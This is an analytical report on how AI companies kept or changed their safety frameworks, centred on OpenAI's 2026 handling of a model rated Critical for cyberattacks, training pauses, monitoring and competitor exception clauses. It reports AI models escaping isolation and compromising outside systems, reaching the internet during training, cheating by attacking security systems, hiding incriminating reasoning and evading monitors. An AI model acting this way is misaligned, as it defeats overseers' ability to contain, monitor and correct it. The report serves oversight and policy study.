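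It is hard to tell how much the latest delay will cost. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% at the market open after the announcement, so investors apparently did not expect it to do serious harm. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and the rise may also reflect weekend rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

Amodei wants lawmakers to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before any company uses a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic's own trial lasts 14 days. He could defend the difference with the argument from February, that a company that waits much longer than its rivals only lets them take the lead. His critics see the difference as evidence that Anthropic will voluntarily slow down only as far as it can without falling behind its rivals.

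## What happened when OpenAI's model reached the highest threshold?

Anthropic deleted its pause commitment before it had to pause. OpenAI still had one in the summer of 2026, when its staff found that a new model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

### An earlier promise of computing power

OpenAI had promised substantial resources for safety once before. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days.

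Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen anonymous sources who knew the team's work, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips and had never given it anything close to 20%. OpenAI could have argued that it still had three years left to deliver, but it had already dissolved the team that was supposed to receive the computing power, so it probably broke the promise. The promise gave an exact figure but no yearly amounts, and nobody outside the company could check what the team received.

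### What changed between 2023 and 2025

Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI scored each model's dangerous abilities before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the second score was Medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that score was High or lower. If a model scored Critical without safeguards, OpenAI therefore had to add enough of them to bring the score down to High before continuing development. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the separate threshold for further training.

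In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the second score, calling the method flawed, and began to assess each safeguard separately. There is a good argument for this change, since a model trained to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on a test of dangerous skills, and that result shows little about what a determined attacker could get out of it. The drawback is that OpenAI replaced a score with a judgement that the remaining risk is small enough.

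In 2023 OpenAI planned to test its models at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled. The 2025 version of the framework ties most tests to a planned release, though OpenAI also tests a model during development if its forecasts suggest the model could already be dangerous. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, along with models that act alone for long periods or copy themselves. It gave less priority to safety drills, in which staff rehearse an emergency, because it preferred to test its safeguards by continuously attacking them.

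In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, OpenAI announced a dedicated Preparedness team to do the research and monitoring. The 2025 version of the framework no longer assigns this team any responsibilities. OpenAI dissolved the team in July 2026, according to The Next Web, and has described the move as streamlining ahead of a possible stock market listing. Dissolving the team broke no commitment in the version then in force, but it happened weeks before OpenAI had to apply the strictest part of the framework for the first time.

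### What OpenAI had promised to do at Critical

A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI feared that a single person could use such a model to hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

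The 2025 version requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security standards adequate for that level. It also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model. Extra protection applies to models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical as well as to those that already have. This protection must work against malicious people inside or outside the company and against the model itself.

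These requirements leave some doubt about when a halt should end. The most natural reading is that OpenAI may resume work once it has written the missing standard and that work meets it. OpenAI had planned an update to the framework that could have set out this standard, but it had not made the update when Astra arrived.

### Two pauses and a release

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, as OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running on its research computers in any task where they could execute code or reach the internet. It later restored these tasks one by one under stricter controls. For two weeks, it also paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model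 attempts tasks and gets rewarded for good results.

Astra was not involved in the incident. On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI's staff concluded that they could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The company published this finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

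OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work on Astra. Mia Glaese, a safety lead at OpenAI, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored perfectly on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, staff built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control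 of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. The group included the US government and companies OpenAI had already approved for cybersecurity work, according to Fortune (2026).

The evidence that Astra was safe enough to release was substantial, but it came from OpenAI's own tests. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for Sol. Other safeguards would still have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of these tests and Astra in none.

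However, Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading the reasoning they write before acting, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to sabotage certain tasks, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI disclosed this weakness the day it released Astra, although it had just made monitoring one of the model's main safeguards.

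The second pause came less than three weeks later. On 20 September, a model in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent a question to a public chatbot. The monitoring system detected the message within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) explains that the run continued for about another two and a half hours because the automatic shutdown failed.

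A month earlier, OpenAI had set a rule for alerts about likely violations of a critical security boundary. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. Assuming that unauthorised internet access counts as such a violation, staff paused the activity roughly two hours late. A model asking a chatbot a question does little harm, but the delay would have mattered with a more dangerous action. A safety drill might have revealed this problem.

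In its safety case for the run, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training, evaluation and tool use of all its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and attacked the system again to look for others. The pause lasted until 1 October.

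During the pause, OpenAI also postponed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported the decision on 28 September, the day before OpenAI's president was due to attend a White House event on AI.

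### New rules for training

On the same day, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases covering its training runs. OpenAI thinks structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". It doesn't yet expect them to be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language account by 卜, describes how the process should work. The team responsible for a run argues that its alignment training, isolation and monitoring are adequate. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the first team has to answer. The case goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

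These vetoes are a stronger check than the Safety Advisory Group, which cannot block a release under the framework. But only executives hold them, and the guidelines are best practices that OpenAI was still introducing and expected to change.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out further procedures on 18 November. OpenAI now treats research, use by its own staff and public release as separate stages, and a model must pass a safety review before moving from one to the next. It trains frontier models without an internet connection and monitors all their activity during research and internal use. Because OpenAI does not yet trust alignment to prevent harm during research, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring at that stage.

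A central system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher did not write an off switch into their own program. If Control Room fails, frontier models on research tasks also stop. The system directly addresses the failure of 20 September, but a person or an automatic monitor still has to give the order to stop.

OpenAI has also tested its new isolation by having its strongest models attack it. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks meant to be separate, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It is better to find these weaknesses in a test than in an incident, but they show how hard it is to know that a model is properly isolated.

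### Comparing the text with the conduct

The table compares the April 2025 version with what OpenAI did in 2026.

| What the framework calls for | What OpenAI did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold | Tightened security and expanded testing for Astra by 7 August | Kept |
| Halt development of a Critical model until safeguards for that level are specified | Paused much of the work on Astra, but not all of it | Impossible to check from outside |
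| Have adequate safeguards during development | Added isolation, encryption and monitoring; a model still reached the internet on 20 September | Kept in part |
| Have adequate safeguards before release | Judged Astra's safeguards sufficient and limited access to its hacking abilities | Kept, by OpenAI's own assessment |
| Review safeguards that do not work as expected | Paused its most capable models, fixed the gap and tested for more | Kept, with more than the text required |
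| Publish test results, safeguards and reasons for a release | Published two announcements and a system card | Kept |
| Review the framework at least once a year | Announced a rewrite in August 2026, 16 months after the last version | Impossible to check from outside |

Whether OpenAI kept its most important promise, to halt development, depends on when the promise took effect. If it took effect on 1 September, when OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical, OpenAI may never have had to halt, because it announced on the same day that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. If it took effect on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical, OpenAI should have stopped all development until it had specified the safeguards. It did announce stricter security requirements that day and stopped the work that failed to meet them. Those requirements may have been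 the standard that the framework called for, but OpenAI did not present them that way.

OpenAI followed its framework most clearly with its largest run, which was for future versions of Astra. It held the run back while it developed new safety and security requirements, and restarted it on 28 August once they were in place. This closely matches what the framework describes, whether or not the promise formally applied yet. OpenAI didn't designate Astra as Critical until four days after the restart, which shows that the date of the formal decision mattered little in practice.

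OpenAI kept its definition of the threshold as Astra approached it. The wording it applied in September was almost identical to the 2025 text. Anthropic, by contrast, narrowed its standard for protecting model weights eight days before it activated its ASL-3 safeguards.

Several of OpenAI's actions went beyond what its framework requires. The first pause covered models other than Astra, and the second covered all of the company's most capable models, although the framework requires only a review when safeguards do not work as expected. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. The framework did not clearly require this, because OpenAI had rated Sol as High rather than Critical.

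### The gap around internal models

A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible for the July incident. It was about the same scale as Sol, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

The framework did not rule out this arrangement. It covers agents that OpenAI uses only internally if they are a substantial advance on what came before, but a model comparable to Sol might not qualify. For models with High cybersecurity abilities, it requires safeguards against misalignment in any "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI does not define the phrase, and whether an evaluation counts as a deployment is debatable. The framework's first version was less closely tied to releases because it called for tests at every doubling of computing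 power, but it might not have required anyone to monitor the model either.

OpenAI warned in 2025 that models able to get past isolation or monitoring could compromise its ability to track and reduce every other risk. It listed constant monitoring by another AI as one possible safeguard. But its firm requirements mostly concerned release and large-scale use, and this danger appeared during a test.

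OpenAI says the safeguards it was using for customers at the time would have prevented the incident. It bases this on tests it ran afterwards, which outsiders have not confirmed. If OpenAI is right, it already had the necessary protection but had not applied it to its own research. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work.

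OpenAI now recognises that research can be riskier than ordinary use. A model in development may not have finished its safety training, and it may act many times without anyone reading each step. Researchers also sometimes use a model on a scale that few customers would. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on a mathematical problem. A rule designed around public releases will therefore not cover some of the most dangerous uses.

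### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors, though the figure varies widely between tasks. At that rate, the monitors use 20 units of computing power for every 100 used by the monitored models, or a sixth of the combined total. Their share of the whole company's computing power must be smaller, because OpenAI doesn't monitor everything it runs in this way. The Next Web's description of the monitoring as "a fifth of the machine" is therefore too high.

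The similarity to the 20% promised to the Superalignment team is a coincidence. That team had to ask for its computing power, and managers could refuse each request in favour of something more urgent. The computing power for monitoring is built into every run that requires it, so a team that wants to train a model has to provide it. One success and one failure don't establish a rule, but building the requirement into each run would probably work better because it doesn't depend on managers approving requests.

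OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the July incident alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Astra came out a few weeks late, and the second pause took another 11 days.

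Astra's safeguards also affect customers. OpenAI warned that they would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. None of this quantifies the losses from the pauses, and most of the paused work resumed within weeks. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will accept a short delay to its most important projects. Accepting a pause of many months, such as the one Anthropic feared it would need, would be much harder.

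### The rewrite that has not appeared

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework it promised in August, which is meant to cover training as well as release. Posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November include new model reports and the announcement of Control Room, but no new framework. The procedures of 18 November are a separate document.

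OpenAI never set a deadline, so it has not missed one. Taking time may even be sensible, because the company learned a good deal from the September pause that a version written in August would have left out. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how four outside groups began assessing its safeguards from inside the company in November. Their findings could also improve the text.

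But the delay means that OpenAI's strictest rules are in blog posts, while the 2025 version is still its formal policy. OpenAI (2026) called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks as recently as May. The framework doesn't mention that OpenAI now trains its frontier models offline or that senior leaders can veto a run, so the company could drop either practice without amending it.

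On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for safety standards that all developers would share. If OpenAI published its own revised framework, other companies would have something more definite to compare themselves with.

### Did the threshold work, or did the incident?

On one reading, the threshold worked as OpenAI intended. Staff tested Astra, found that it might be Critical and told the public within a day. The company then slowed the work, built protections and released the model with restrictions. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". This reading best explains why Astra, which had nothing to do with the incident, got stricter treatment than any other model, and why OpenAI limited access to the model's hacking abilities.

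The other reading is that OpenAI was responding mostly to the Hugging Face incident rather than to its framework. OpenAI said in its September announcement that the two-week pause followed the incident and was meant to harden the training systems. The company had stopped some research tasks before it knew that Astra might be Critical. It then extended monitoring to models below the threshold and designed one of its main tests of Astra around what had gone wrong in July.

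OpenAI's actions at earlier thresholds give some support to the second reading. It prepared stronger safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached High in biology, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not pause at either threshold. The comparison is imperfect because the framework does not require a halt at High. But the framework does require some protection against misaligned models at High in cybersecurity, and five months after the February release OpenAI was still running a powerful research model without monitoring.

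The September pause supports the same conclusion. OpenAI stopped work on all its most capable models, even though no model had crossed a new threshold and the immediate harm was slight. An incident had shown that a specific assumption was false, which is easier to act on than a judgement that a model might be dangerous. After July, OpenAI also had good reason to fear a second public failure.

The threshold and the incident probably had different effects. The threshold determined which model got the strictest protection and under what conditions OpenAI could release it. The incident seems to have prompted the broad pauses and led OpenAI to realize that its research systems needed protection too. It also made the framework easier to follow, because by 7 August OpenAI had already spent about a month securing those systems. Without that work, OpenAI would have had to choose between a longer halt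 and a lower standard for Astra.

A model that reached Critical in biology or self-improvement, without an incident beforehand, would be a better test of the threshold by itself.

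## How does commercial pressure act on a commitment?

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted weeks, and the company could afford them. A more expensive promise is harder to keep, and a company usually learns the full cost only when it has to keep the promise. By then it has often gained what it wanted from making it. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and the best-known account of it is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). The summary of their Nobel Prize-winning work (2004) describes it as a problem for many kinds of policy, including taxes and monetary policy.

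### Why a good plan stops looking good

In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain. If people believed it would never pay for dams, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses exist, the government will find the dams worth the money, so they build there and the government pays for the dams.

Patents raise the same difficulty. A government promises inventors a monopoly so that they will invent things, but once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it. A government that decided each case afresh would never honour a patent, and people would have less reason to invent.

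Kydland and Prescott stressed that a policymaker can think carefully about the whole future at every step and still end up with a worse result than a fixed rule would have given. In their simplest model, which has two periods, what people do in the first period, *x₁*, depends partly on the policy they expect in the second, *π₂*. When the second period arrives, *x₁* has already happened, so the policymaker chooses *π₂* without counting its effect on *x₁*, which the best plan would have counted. The two choices agree only if expectations of *π₂* did not affect *x₁*, or if changing *x₁* would not have mattered.

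A pause commitment probably has much of its effect before any pause. Researchers may join a company because of it, and lawmakers may feel less need to act. By the time a model crosses the threshold, those people have already made their decisions, and the company faces only the cost of pausing. Staff inside the company also have less reason to finish the safeguards on time if they expect their leaders to move a deadline rather than hold back a model.

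The usual remedy is to bind oneself in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, one of its board members rejected this approach, contrasting the new, more flexible policy with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor.

### Keep, break or amend?

A simple model with invented numbers shows how a company might weigh a promise that falls due. Keeping the promise would delay a product, for a loss of 10. Breaking it would damage the company's reputation, for a loss of 30, if outsiders found out. The chance of that is 50%, so the expected loss is 15. Openly amending the promise would bring bad publicity, for a loss of only 5, so the company amends it.

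The result changes with the numbers.

| Situation | Keep | Break | Amend | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 15 | 5 | Amend |
| The delay would be short | 3 | 15 | 5 | Keep |
| Outsiders have only a 10% chance of finding out | 10 | 3 | 5 | Break |
| Outsiders are certain to find out | 10 | 30 | 5 | Amend |
| Amending is costly because someone else must agree | 10 | 15 | 20 | Keep |
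| Amending is costly, and detection is only 10% likely | 10 | 3 | 20 | Break |
| Amending is costly, detection is certain, and the pause would be very long | 100 | 30 | 20 | Amend |

Better detection does not make this company keep its promise if it loses little by amending, because it would amend the promise rather than break it. If amending would lose it more, the company will break the promise instead when it is unlikely to get caught. When keeping the promise costs 10 and getting caught breaking it means a reputational loss of 30, the company keeps the promise only if amending would lose it more than 10 and the chance of detection is above one in three. If keeping the promise costs 100, a reputational loss of 30 is too small to make the company keep it, even if it is certain to be caught.

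The same numbers can show time inconsistency. Suppose the promise originally earned the company 12 in trust. Keeping it would leave the company 2 ahead, so making it was sensible. Amending it later leaves the company 7 ahead, but only if nobody saw the amendment coming. If people had expected it, they would not have trusted the company, and the promise would have earned nothing. A company whose audience is hard to fool would therefore do better if it could not amend so easily.

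Amending a commitment can also become more damaging as the deadline gets closer. Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, said one reason he didn't want to wait was that he thought a change at the last possible moment would send a much worse signal to other companies. If waiting makes an amendment more damaging, a company that expects trouble will amend early. Amending also takes effort. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year before it came out, although a year of internal argument is much less of a burden than a pause that might last for years.

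The model leaves out a great deal, including the possibility that the company's leaders care about safety. If they placed a value of 6 on the safety gained by keeping the promise, the net cost of keeping it would be 4, and they would keep it. The promise might also have been a mistake. If removing a bad rule saved 8 in wasted work, amending the promise would leave the company 3 better off, and the company would be right to do it. An outsider would see the same amendment whether the company was correcting a mistake or avoiding a cost.

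The model also leaves out the harm that an unsafe release might do to the public, so the option that is best for the company may be terrible for everyone else. It leaves out reinterpretation too, which can hurt the company less than any of the three options because it avoids both the publicity of an amendment and a breach the company can't deny.

### Less time for testing

A company under pressure can also keep a promise to test its models but rush the tests. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine a new model, when it had once given them months. Both newspapers relied largely on unnamed insiders. OpenAI denied cutting corners in the first case and said in the second that automation had made its tests more efficient.

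In its 2025 framework, published days after the second report, OpenAI wrote that it could now release better models "more often than ever" and needed automated tests that suited the faster pace, with occasional slower studies to check the tests. Under the framework, outside evaluators take part if a release seems to warrant it and "when available and feasible".

Automated tests can run thousands of questions overnight, which frees experts for harder problems. But these tests measure substitutes for the real danger, such as answers to questions about laboratory work, and only slower studies can show whether those answers would help somebody build a weapon. A tight schedule cuts into the slower studies most, so a company may keep relying on its quick tests without learning whether they are accurate. OpenAI's framework sets no minimum number of days for testing, so even a very rushed test would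 not necessarily violate it.

In more recent cases, companies relied on old tests when they released new models. Gallagher describes one such case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article about cases tracked by The Midas Project. In February 2026, Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied because Deep Think ran on that model, and later added that Google had run further safety tests before the launch.

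A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model from the start. If so, people used a new frontier model for a week while Google referred them to an older model's evaluations. This suggests that the product was ready to launch before the evidence was ready to publish, though it doesn't show that Google skipped any tests.

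Anthropic responded to similar time pressure by changing what its Risk Reports must cover. Since July 2026, a report may describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic said this would make it easier to be thorough without adding very recent changes at short notice. That is a good reason, but a newly published report may now omit the company's newest model.

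Companies sometimes accept a delay for safety reasons. OpenAI postponed a model in September 2026 because it fell short on safety. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic held back new advanced models in November so that its safety measures could keep up. Outsiders would need to know how many days testers had with each model to tell whether testing is still getting shorter. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests but not how long they took.

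### Pressure on the judgement

If-then commitments depend heavily on one decision, whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the company that makes this decision would also bear the consequences. Karnofsky has described feeling "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of its higher thresholds, its policy would have required a pause or a slowdown, and he saw little public benefit in one company stopping alone. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

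This is unusually direct evidence, since people inside companies rarely describe such pressure in public. But Karnofsky had a reason to emphasise the pressure, because it supported the rewrite he was defending. GovAI similarly notes that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that thresholds had been crossed, which could have misled the public about the risk.

He may be right that no single call was unreasonable, but the calls could still be biased as a group. Suppose a company makes ten close decisions on ambiguous evidence and finds each time that the model is just below the threshold. Each finding might be defensible, but ten in a row would suggest that something besides the evidence was influencing them. Nobody outside Anthropic can check for such a pattern, because the company doesn't publish a list of its close calls.

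A company can also accept that a model has crossed a threshold but dispute which safeguards its framework then requires. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Its framework requires safeguards against misalignment at that level before large-scale internal use. Gallagher reports that OpenAI acknowledged, on page 29 of its safety report, that its measures might not appear to meet the requirement. The company called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant to apply only if the model could also act alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler thought the wording was clear.

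OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework's text, but not much. The framework's description of the danger mentions models that combine hacking skills with the ability to act alone, but its list of required safeguards contains no such condition. Elsewhere, the framework proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that reaches High in any category. OpenAI's reading is therefore best classed as a reinterpretation. It was convenient because it made the requirement depend on an ability that the company could not reliably test for.

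xAI had a threshold that left much less room for interpretation. In August 2025 it said it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it can write and run code.

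A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. xAI may have made the model more honest until it passed, which is the purpose of a threshold, or it may have trained the model to do well on that particular test. The score alone doesn't show which. But because the threshold was an exact number, an outside group could at least spot the problem, whereas the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about how to interpret a sentence.

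Karnofsky expected that Anthropic would find it easier to be candid about risk once an unwelcome finding no longer meant a pause. The record so far fits this, since the company announced in November 2026, nine months after removing the pause requirement, that it had met its threshold for automated research. But a company can also be candid when a finding does oblige it to stop. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical while its framework still required it to halt development of such a model, though it had already prepared the safeguards it considered sufficient.

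### How the competitor clauses grew

Competitor clauses at least address commercial pressure openly. When METR first described safety frameworks in 2023, it suggested that a careful company might continue if others were rushing ahead and it had exhausted every other way of stopping them. The company would have to tell its staff, board and the government that it was using the exception and that its work was no longer safe.

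Anthropic's first policy contained a much narrower exception, in the main text. Anthropic said it could imagine loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help to prevent it. It would do so only after consulting government authorities, and would explain its reasons in public as far as possible. A footnote also excluded rivals' models from the normal level of risk, so that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too. Anthropic's stated reason was to avoid a "race to the bottom".

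In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a broader clause in a footnote.

| Version | What must happen first | What the company must do in return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A clearly bad actor makes a global catastrophe imminent, and AI would help in the defence | Consult government authorities and explain the case publicly where possible |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and seriously endangers the world | Acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate |
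| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Acknowledge the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, stay more protective than the other developer and share evidence of this |

The 2024 clause no longer required a rogue state or an emergency in which AI would help with the defence. Anthropic could also act on a forecast, because a rival needed only to be "on track" to pass the threshold. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer was already endangering the world, its own models would add only a little to the danger, which was close to the argument it had rejected in its 2023 footnote.

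OpenAI's clause is stricter on several points, since it requires confirmation that the rival has already acted and sets a minimum for OpenAI's own protections. But OpenAI's framework also takes rivals into account in routine reviews, where the clause's conditions do not apply. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it must consider the existing risk from other companies' models. If the group decided that a danger was already widespread and that weaker safeguards would therefore be enough, OpenAI might not have to say that it had made an exception.

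Neither company appears to have used its clause. Anthropic removed its version in 2026, when it made its strongest safeguards depend from the start on what rivals do. It also added a commitment to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if that safeguard is significantly better and Anthropic could match it at similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

### Can every company have an exception?

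The main argument for these clauses is that a company that stops alone may fall behind without making the world safer. Anthropic gave this argument for dropping its pause commitment. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Amodei considers the race to the bottom "very real", but believes companies can counteract it by setting an example.

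The argument that one more careless company adds very little risk is much weaker for misalignment than for misuse. A criminal who wants help with a weapon needs only one unprotected model, so if a rival already offers one, stronger safeguards elsewhere may achieve little. With misalignment, each company creates a separate risk of losing control of a model. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in this way. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If one company stops, the chance falls to 7.8%, a reduction of almost a fifth.

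If every company has a competitor clause, the least careful one can set the standard for all of them. For example, four companies might have good safeguards and a fifth none. Each of the four could calculate that lowering its own protections would add only slightly to the existing danger, and then lower them while staying a little safer than the fifth. Each may satisfy a condition like OpenAI's if it considers only its own decision, but the number of badly protected models would rise from one to five. To prevent this, each company would have to account for how the others are likely to use the same exception.

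Letting companies act on forecasts makes the problem worse. Under wording like Anthropic's in 2024, two companies could each lower their safeguards because they predicted the other was about to, even though neither had yet done so. OpenAI's requirement to confirm what a rival has done prevents this, but one real lapse could still lead other companies to lower their safeguards.

GovAI defends Anthropic's decision to drop the pause commitment partly because these exceptions are weak. If Anthropic had kept the commitment and relied on its exception clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. GovAI thinks it is better for the company to admit that it wouldn't keep the promise. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. The *AI Safety Index*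 has since found that all four leading developers have weakened or dropped their commitments.

METR had hoped that using an exception would alert others to the danger. Karnofsky came to doubt this, because a company may be unable to show that its models are safe long before it can convince anyone else that they are dangerous. He feared that if a company used the exception then, nobody would react, and other developers would learn that they could drop their commitments whenever it was convenient. He also thinks some companies close to the lead would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. GovAI is more hopeful and thinks a pause could have been a credible warning and might have persuaded others to act. Anthropic's six-week delay may give some idea of how rivals respond, though it was much shorter than the pause Karnofsky had in mind.

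## Do outside reviews and laws make companies keep to their frameworks?

A company deciding whether to break a promise has to consider how likely it is to get caught and how serious the consequences would be. Outside reviews can make getting caught more likely, and laws can make the consequences more serious. Short and Toffel's study of industrial plants suggests that inspection matters more. Outsiders have only recently begun reviewing AI companies' safety work in any depth, and California has required the largest developers to follow their own frameworks only since January 2026.

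### What would a compliance review check?

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an independent party check whether an AI company is following its safety framework. The paper distinguishes this compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and its safeguards are good enough to contain the risk, and a company could pass either one and fail the other. If a framework requires a test every six months, a compliance reviewer checks the dates and records, while an adequacy reviewer considers whether the test would detect a dangerous model.

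The proposal comes in three sizes.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four accounting firm | An accounting firm and a firm that tests AI models | An accounting firm and experts on the relevant dangers |
| What do they see? | Public documents and organisation charts | Internal reports and interviews with staff as well | Evidence of daily practice and technical systems as well |
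| What do they check against? | The framework as written | A short list of specific controls | A full list of specific controls |
| What does the public learn? | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary of the findings |
| Does a failure delay anything? | No | Some actions, until the company complies in a few key areas | Some actions, until the company complies in key areas |
| How often? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

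A control is a specific requirement that a reviewer can mark as met or unmet. For example, a promise to protect model weights might become a rule that two people must approve each request for access. When a promise is vague, such as Anthropic's promise to make a "strong attempt" not to increase risk, whoever writes the controls has to decide what it means, and that decision could matter more than the review itself.

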